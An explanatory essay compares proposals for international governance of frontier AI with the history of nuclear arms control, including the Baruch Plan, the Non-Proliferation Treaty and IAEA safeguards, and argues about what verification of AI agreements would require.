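# AI regulation and nuclear arms control: which regimes were built, how long they took, and how far the comparison holds

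## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

Arms control means agreements between states to limit the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. Since 1945 governments have negotiated such limits for nuclear, chemical and other weapons, and have built regimes around the ones that lasted. A regime is a treaty together with the rules, institutions and inspection practices that make it work. Since 2023 company heads, officials and researchers have proposed that governments build something similar for frontier models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. They worry that people could use such models to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that developers could lose control of the models.

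Earlier regimes offer a way to estimate how long governments would need if they decided to limit advanced AI together. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic write that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and that AI does not leave that much time. They report that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months.

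How long the nuclear regime took to build depends on whether one counts to the treaty or to its strengthening. Robichaud (2023), in the magazine *Asterisk*, says serious negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1965. The treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, followed in 1968. But by his account, it took three decades, an Indian nuclear test and the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme before governments acted to make the regime strong. Even three years is long by the standards of AI. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, roughly a five-hundredfold increase.

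### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

No one can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, so a state has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the spent fuel. The state also needs a delivery vehicle, such as a bomber or a missile, to use the weapon at a distance.

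Knowledge has been a weaker barrier. The know-how did not stay secret for long, as Robichaud recounts, and countries of modest means such as Pakistan and North Korea eventually built the bomb. Governments have therefore mostly tried to control objects. Checks on the spread of nuclear weapons centre on fissile material and the plants that make it, while the treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt largely with delivery vehicles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the subject of Anderson and Nelson's *The INF Treaty*, the two powers agreed to dismantle all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but each could keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

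A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. For a frontier model, the run needs thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, a large supply of electricity, training data, algorithms that determine how the model learns, and staff who know how to combine all this. The result is a set of numbers called weights, stored in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

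Most proposals that borrow from nuclear regimes concentrate on compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it, because chips and power lines don't move as easily as data, algorithms and weights. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market, according to Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates manufacturing.

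Compute occupies roughly the place in AI that fissile material occupies in nuclear weapons. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early study of how states might check an AI treaty, works from that premise. The comparison is loose, however. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so an inspector learns something from finding it in the wrong place. Finding ten thousand AI chips reveals very little, because the same chips can run a customer-service program or train a dangerous model. Robichaud thinks outsiders can locate and observe large clusters of servers, while Favaro and Clark of Anthropic call training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both can be right, because a satellite can photograph the building and its power supply but cannot show what the machines inside are calculating.

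In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that a governance structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. For AI that poses minimal risk, Vermeer uses the development of the internet as the analogue. If dangerous models became cheap to train on ordinary computers, the danger would grow, but the case for the nuclear model would weaken.

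### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, describe it as the operational backbone of any arms control regime. A state can do some of it without anyone's permission through national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and sensors. It uses these to watch another state from outside that state's territory, for example to count missile silos. Seeing inside a factory usually takes an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules.

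In the nuclear field, these tools have two different uses, and in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear policy, complain that people writing about AI often confuse the two. One is what they call intra-state verification, which is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Its safeguards are checks that a country does not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors try to detect any diversion of a significant quantity in time for others to react. A state that refuses or breaks safeguards it has accepted is in noncompliance.

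Inter-state verification, in which governments check compliance with a bargain about their own arms, has no standard form. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on checking AI agreements, describes how American inspectors worked outside a Russian missile factory for two decades, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors kept a similar watch in Utah. At the other extreme, Panda and McKeon point to the monitoring network of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which works entirely at a distance.

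The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, uses the slogan "trust but verify" for arms control between Washington and Moscow, and "never trust, just verify" for inspections of peaceful nuclear material. The slogans obscure the more important difference, which is what the inspected country has given up. A country under full IAEA safeguards has renounced nuclear weapons, so any diversion of this material towards a bomb is a breach. The parties to a missile treaty both remain nuclear powers. Their inspectors check whether a rival's forces stay within the agreed limits, at sites where the host has military secrets to protect.

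Suppose a country with no frontier AI developer of its own hosts a large data centre, and has promised that nobody will train a model there above a certain size without safety tests. An international agency could do a job like the IAEA's by comparing the operator's declarations with chip records and electricity use. The host would have good reason to want a clean report, since its supply of chips may depend on one.

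*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation and to let the other side monitor it. Both go on developing AI, but each gets warning that the other is about to make a large advance. Each country is inspected by its chief competitor, and Daley argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose information of strategic value.

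Someone who proposes an IAEA for AI to restrain the American–Chinese race is giving the institution from the first example the task from the second. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspection only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect nearly every country except the ones that lead in AI. The opposite error is to treat missile inspections as a template for supervising cloud companies around the world. Those inspections depended on reciprocity between two powers with comparable arsenals, and a country that only rents out computing capacity has nothing comparable to offer in return.

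The confusion also distorts estimates of time, because how long it took to staff and equip a permanent agency is poor evidence of how long two rivals would take to strike a bargain. Panda and McKeon hold that missing technology limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles were political. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, argues instead that adversaries could not agree on limits until someone had built the equipment to check them. If the Center is right, engineers could shorten the wait for an AI agreement by starting work on verification equipment now. On Panda and McKeon's account, starting early is still worthwhile but would not produce an agreement by itself.

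### Who draws the comparison

Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology as early as 2019, but the popular form of the comparison dates from 22 May 2023, when OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute, with power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Developers working below the threshold would not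 need licences or audits.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon proposed an equivalent of the IAEA too, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted. Altman also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises American nuclear power plants and has no part in arms control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Academics followed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Hatz attributes the analogy's appeal to three resemblances. AI is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and dangerous ones; its worst risks fall on whole societies; and the contest for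 leadership in AI resembles the Cold War arms race.

By 2026 people were using the comparison for opposite purposes. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*), which is an argument for denying a rival the technology. President Trump and the US Department of Energy have called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0" (Angry Planet, *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*), which treats the nuclear precedent as a race to build.

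The UN Security Council heard proposals for restraint on 23 September 2026, at what was reportedly its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei proposed systems for evaluation and verification, along with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that these proposals conflicted with Trump's statement to the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI.

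Altman returned to the 2023 idea in October. He told OpenAI staff that he leaned towards a body like the IAEA and opposed letting one company get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He added that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime. This account comes from Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

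### What a regime has to supply

Any regime needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a body to judge them, and a consequence for them. The table shows how two nuclear treaties provided each of these and how Daley's imagined agreement would.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | INF Treaty | Imagined US–China agreement on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them | No US or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Each side declares large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring |
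| Way to see breaches | IAEA safeguards | On-site inspections and national technical means | Tamper-evident records of chip use, checked against chip inventories |
| Body to judge | The IAEA's governing board | Each government for itself, with a joint commission for disputes | A joint technical secretariat examines the evidence; the parties define a serious breach beforehand |
| Consequence | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Withdrawal by the other side | Measures that the parties agree beforehand |

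Between rivals, the last two places are the hardest to fill because no higher authority can bind the parties. When the United States concluded that Russia had deployed a forbidden missile, its main remedy was to leave the INF Treaty. Anderson and Nelson record that in February 2019 it announced it would withdraw unless Russia dismantled the weapon. AI proposals tend to lack detail in the same area. OpenAI's founders did not say in 2023 what would happen to a country that turned the inspectors away. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they name no penalty for cheating.

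Daley provides for consequences, and he acknowledges that his design assumes both governments already prefer mutual warning to surprise. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would lose by giving warning, so it would have little reason to sign.

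## Why did the first plan for international control of the atom fail?

In 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Within a year it offered to give them up if an international authority first took control of the technology everywhere else. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### An authority to own the dangerous plants

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies. Bohr urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations, arguing that an arms race would otherwise follow the war. He had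 no detailed scheme for inspecting plants or disposing of weapons. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

Few other people in either government knew about the bomb, so serious planning began only after the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. Diplomacy then moved quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, dates the first joint declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada to November 1945. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December, and in January 1946 the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control.

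The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare the American position. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did the technical work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, drafted much of what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946.

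The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to track what happened to the product and guess at the owner's intentions. The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made fissionable material, and carry out all research with military uses. Countries could still run power reactors, but the Authority would supply the fuel and would license and inspect the reactors.

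This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Because no government could lawfully own an enrichment plant, any government that had one would have been in breach, whatever it said the plant was for. In case the scheme collapsed, the consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a strategic balance, so that no country would end up with all of them if governments seized the ones on their soil.

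The consultants deliberately left penalties out of their plan because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a US Department of Energy history. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The consultants also did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether it would destroy its existing ones or hand them to the United Nations.

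The plan also had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that the fuel would still run a reactor but would not explode. Without this, the Authority might have been handing out bomb material. The report conceded that a skilled team could remove the added isotope. Other scientists, and General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb programme, attacked the idea soon after publication, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never succeeded.

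### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946 he presented a revised version to the UN Commission.

According to OSTI's history, Baruch's one major change was to enforcement. He demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. A simple majority would decide, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Zaidi and Dafoe find other important changes. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, and he made a survey of Soviet resources the plan's first step.

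Acheson and Lilienthal had put the handover of American bombs at the end of the process, and Baruch kept that order. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, his plan required the United States to eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two UN committees would exchange scientific information and oversee compliance, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone had a working way to check that other countries were not building bombs.

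The Commission voted on the American approach at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since no system of control could work without the Soviet Union, its abstention amounted to a veto. The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947, and a second report that September changed nothing. Wu writes that the negotiators admitted a stalemate in their third report, in May 1948. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test. The United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 essay, and the IAEA, which followed in 1957, was much weaker.

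### Why the two sides did not agree

Much of the argument was about who would give something up first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both cards, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control.

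It is hard to see what order of steps would have satisfied both governments. Only the United States had bombs, so each step exposed one government more than the other. In December 1945, State Department officials tried to loosen the sequence by allowing later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. But when Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, Truman was angry and Byrnes had to put them back.

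Inspections could also have made the Soviet Union easier to attack. American military planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets there because they knew so little about the country. Several senior generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union could get the bomb. A survey of Soviet atomic sites would have given the planners a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their country's existence.

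The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, though it probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the UN's voting rules. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

Secrecy did more damage, because it distorted American estimates of how long the monopoly would last. Groves usually said twenty years, relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. He could not mention that effort, so few people were able to challenge his estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the country's wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing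 their case properly. In 1949, only months before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. The size of the American arsenal was just as little known. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Officials who believed that the monopoly would last and the stockpile was large had little reason to bargain them away.

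Domestic politics also made the American offer harsher. Byrnes had kept powerful senators out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they undermined it. The scientists who had campaigned hardest for international control spent much of 1946 on a domestic dispute over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy. In February news broke of Soviet spies inside the atomic programme, and public support for sharing anything with Moscow fell.

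A more generous American offer would still have needed Stalin's consent, and most of the evidence suggests that he would have refused. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, but Soviet documents from the time are consistent with it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) discusses papers from Stalin's personal files, which deal mostly with the last three months of 1946. The introduction to the Digital Archive's collection of these papers, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

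The United States was hardly more willing than the Soviet Union to reach an agreement. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and officials counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one with softer terms. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on control by the middle of 1946, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. Robichaud says the plan failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat.

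Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, because the reluctance of either the American or the Soviet government would have been enough to defeat the plan. Secrecy and domestic politics added to the reluctance in Washington, but removing them would not have changed Stalin's mind. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan could have succeeded only if history had been very different, for instance if the two powers had had equal forces, or if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

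### What a single failure can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe are nevertheless struck by how far the idea got. The American government formally proposed that an international body own a whole branch of industry, including plants on American soil. Nobody made a comparable proposal for any other weapon in the 1940s. They conclude that plans that would normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is extremely disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has broken down. Both conditions held in 1946. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and a world war had just ended. Governments were already building new institutions, and the scientists who argued for control had great prestige.

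The opportunity was brief. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. The only detailed plan appeared in March 1946, a month after the spy scandal. If wartime secrecy had not kept so many people from thinking about the problem, a plan might have been ready in the autumn of 1945, when opinion was more favourable.

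Even in late 1945, public support for international control was shallow. In an October poll, 67 percent of Americans wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council. Some officials backed control for reasons that had little to do with its merits. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued for it to the cabinet just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he could hope for a legacy at that point with little personal risk.

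According to Hatz's summary of *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it saw an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what a stable situation would look like and see a benefit in holding back together.

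Both lessons come largely from one episode. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this and advise readers to study how people made decisions along the way instead of relying on the outcome. Their own conclusion holds up fairly well despite resting on one case. A single case is enough to show that a government can adopt a radical plan, even if the plan fails, but it can't show that such a moment will come again. They add that the bomb caused a visible disaster before governments tried to control it, and that a future technology may not.

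The objection weakens the RAND argument more, because that argument depends on why Stalin refused. If he would have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered, the unfairness of the terms was not decisive, and a fairer plan would have failed as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides a second case, but it also locked in the lead of its five recognised nuclear powers. By 1968, however, the countries being held back no longer included either superpower. In 1946 the Soviet Union stood to lose the most, its consent mattered most, and it was already building a bomb.

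The RAND lesson is easier to defend in a narrower form. Baruch's terms gave the Soviet Union sound reasons to refuse and an argument it could make in public, so his offer was a poor test of whether Stalin would have accepted different terms.

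## How long did it take to build checks against the spread of nuclear weapons?

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and 44 years later the agency adopted inspection rules designed to find secret nuclear plants. For most of that time, governments relied on weaker checks.

### From Atoms for Peace to the supplier group

Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly in December 1953 that governments should contribute fissile material to an agency that would make it available for peaceful use. Under the Atoms for Peace programme that followed, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The new agency would leave dangerous plants under national control and check how governments used them, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned the plants itself. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. Its first safeguards, in 1961, covered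 only small reactors, and until the end of the decade it mainly checked that importers were using certain nuclear goods peacefully.

Atoms for Peace also helped to spread the means to make nuclear bombs. By about 1960 many countries were planning or building enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Robichaud writes that the trade in civilian technology sped this up. About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A month earlier, a secret study by the Secretary of Defense had named eight likely newcomers, including Sweden, Japan and Germany.

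According to Baker, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had already persuaded leaders that they had to do more. The United States and the Soviet Union now had a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Talks began in earnest in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The nuclear powers that joined, at first only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. All members kept the right to civilian nuclear energy.

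Many countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. To ease this fear, nuclear powers offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which Baker says was reportedly critical.

The treaty had large gaps at first. Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside it, and France and China did not join until 1992. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Negotiators still had to decide what inspectors could do. In the early 1970s they settled on a standard text, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each country then concluded with the IAEA.

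In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. The US Central Intelligence Agency then listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow.

Exporting countries reacted within months. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Members then wrote the guidelines into their own laws. They could move quickly because only the sellers had to agree, not the countries the rules restricted. Membership of the NPT also grew, from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

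### How safeguards work

Under the standard agreement, a country first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. It also hands over design information such as floor plans. Inspectors check the building against this information during and after construction, which makes it harder to hide a way of removing material.

Each operator then keeps accounts of the nuclear material in each area of its plant, and the government passes them to the IAEA. The basic sum is the same as for any warehouse:

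opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Inspectors visit to check the figures, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, and the host may send escorts. Much of the work is simple. Baker describes inspectors counting items, measuring them with tape and tipping cans to feel whether the weight is right. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. To check movements of material between visits, the IAEA has some operators log each delivery and hold it for a set time, in case an inspector arrives unannounced.

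Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If a seal on a container is intact and the camera has recorded nobody near it, the last measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is broken, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again.

When the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation. It may repeat the measurements, sometimes with part of the plant shut down, or request a special inspection with wider access. If that fails, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council. A country's refusal to let inspectors verify its material is reason enough, even without proof of a diversion. In practice, according to Baker, the agency seems to report only cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious breach. The NPT specifies no penalties. The agency itself can suspend technical help, ask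 for the return of material it has supplied and suspend a country's membership rights, but these measures would do little to stop a government determined to build a bomb.

### The arithmetic of inspection

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect the loss. The IAEA measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the figure allows for material lost in manufacturing. It therefore differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction.

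The agency bases its deadlines on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes a worst case in which the country already has the secret workshops, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts.

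| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if fresh, 3 months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 12 months |

Critics cited by Baker think a competent designer could make a bomb with an eighth to half of these amounts. They also consider the deadlines out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than 1970s equipment.

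Measurement error is a separate problem at very large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. An honest operator's records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for a bomb without the loss standing out from ordinary error. Inspectors at such a plant have to draw up the balance more often and rely more on cameras and seals.

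Measuring every container precisely would take too long, so inspectors take random samples. If an operator has tampered with 50 of 1,000 containers, the first one an inspector picks has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being untouched. If it is, the next has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all 50 after *n* picks is the product of *n* such fractions, which is roughly 0.95 to the power *n*. For 45 picks that comes to about 0.10, so measuring 45 containers gives the inspector about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50.

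Inspectors need to check about 58 containers for a 95 percent chance of detecting diversion, and just under 90 for a 99 percent chance. The IAEA has settled on 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material, reasoning that a government facing those odds will probably not try to divert it.

The operator could tamper with fewer containers. If only five were bad, the inspector would have to open about 370 for the same 90 percent chance. But to collect 8 kg of plutonium, the operator would have to take 1.6 kg from each of five containers, compared with only 160 grams from each of 50. A quick, rough check will detect the larger loss, but detecting the smaller one takes a precise instrument. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements on many containers and precise ones on a small random sample.

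These checks work only if the containers are on the list. Samples from a declared store will not reveal a plant that the government has not declared.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, but it ran a nuclear weapons programme at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. UN inspection teams uncovered and dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

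The negotiators of the early 1970s had left this gap partly on purpose. According to explanations Baker collects, they expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, and they doubted that many countries could build a complete fuel cycle of their own. Baker also quotes an IAEA history, which says governments of the time would have seen short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

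After Iraq, governments took six years to agree on a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that signs this second agreement on top of the first must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges, and other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces with a cloth almost anywhere else in the country, because enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that a laboratory can identify.

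A country may still say that it cannot provide this access, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. This exception exists because some governments argued that their constitutions did not let them open private premises on demand. No country has to sign the protocol, and about 140 had brought it into force by the time Robichaud wrote in 2023, more than 25 years after its adoption.

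The protocol gave inspectors more power to follow up a suspicion, but they still need one to start with. Baker finds that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and considers these tips irreplaceable. Baker argues that inspectors are still needed because other governments may not believe an intelligence service with its own interests and secret methods, and because a finding by an international body can lead to international penalties.

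Under the older system, the IAEA repeatedly missed secret nuclear work. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and the agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA took years to conclude that it was "very likely" a reactor. Part of the evidence came from shipping documents. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

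Baker's 2023 review found no known major failure of the stronger system, which combines a comprehensive agreement with the Additional Protocol. But very few governments have tested it. Baker judges Iran to be the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol. Inspectors took samples at three suspect sites in Iran, at least some of which other governments had pointed out, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran denies that it sought a weapon. The protocol is also voluntary, and countries with something to hide have a reason not to sign it. The agency can be slow as well. At the end of 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

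Inspectors in North Korea did their job, but the country still built a bomb. Soon after it accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

None of this work has been expensive by the standards of national defence. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, according to Baker. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Divided among that many states, the 2022 budget comes to less than $1 million each.

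### Iran, from the 2015 deal to the end of 2026

The IAEA board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in November 2013 and a full settlement with them in July 2015.

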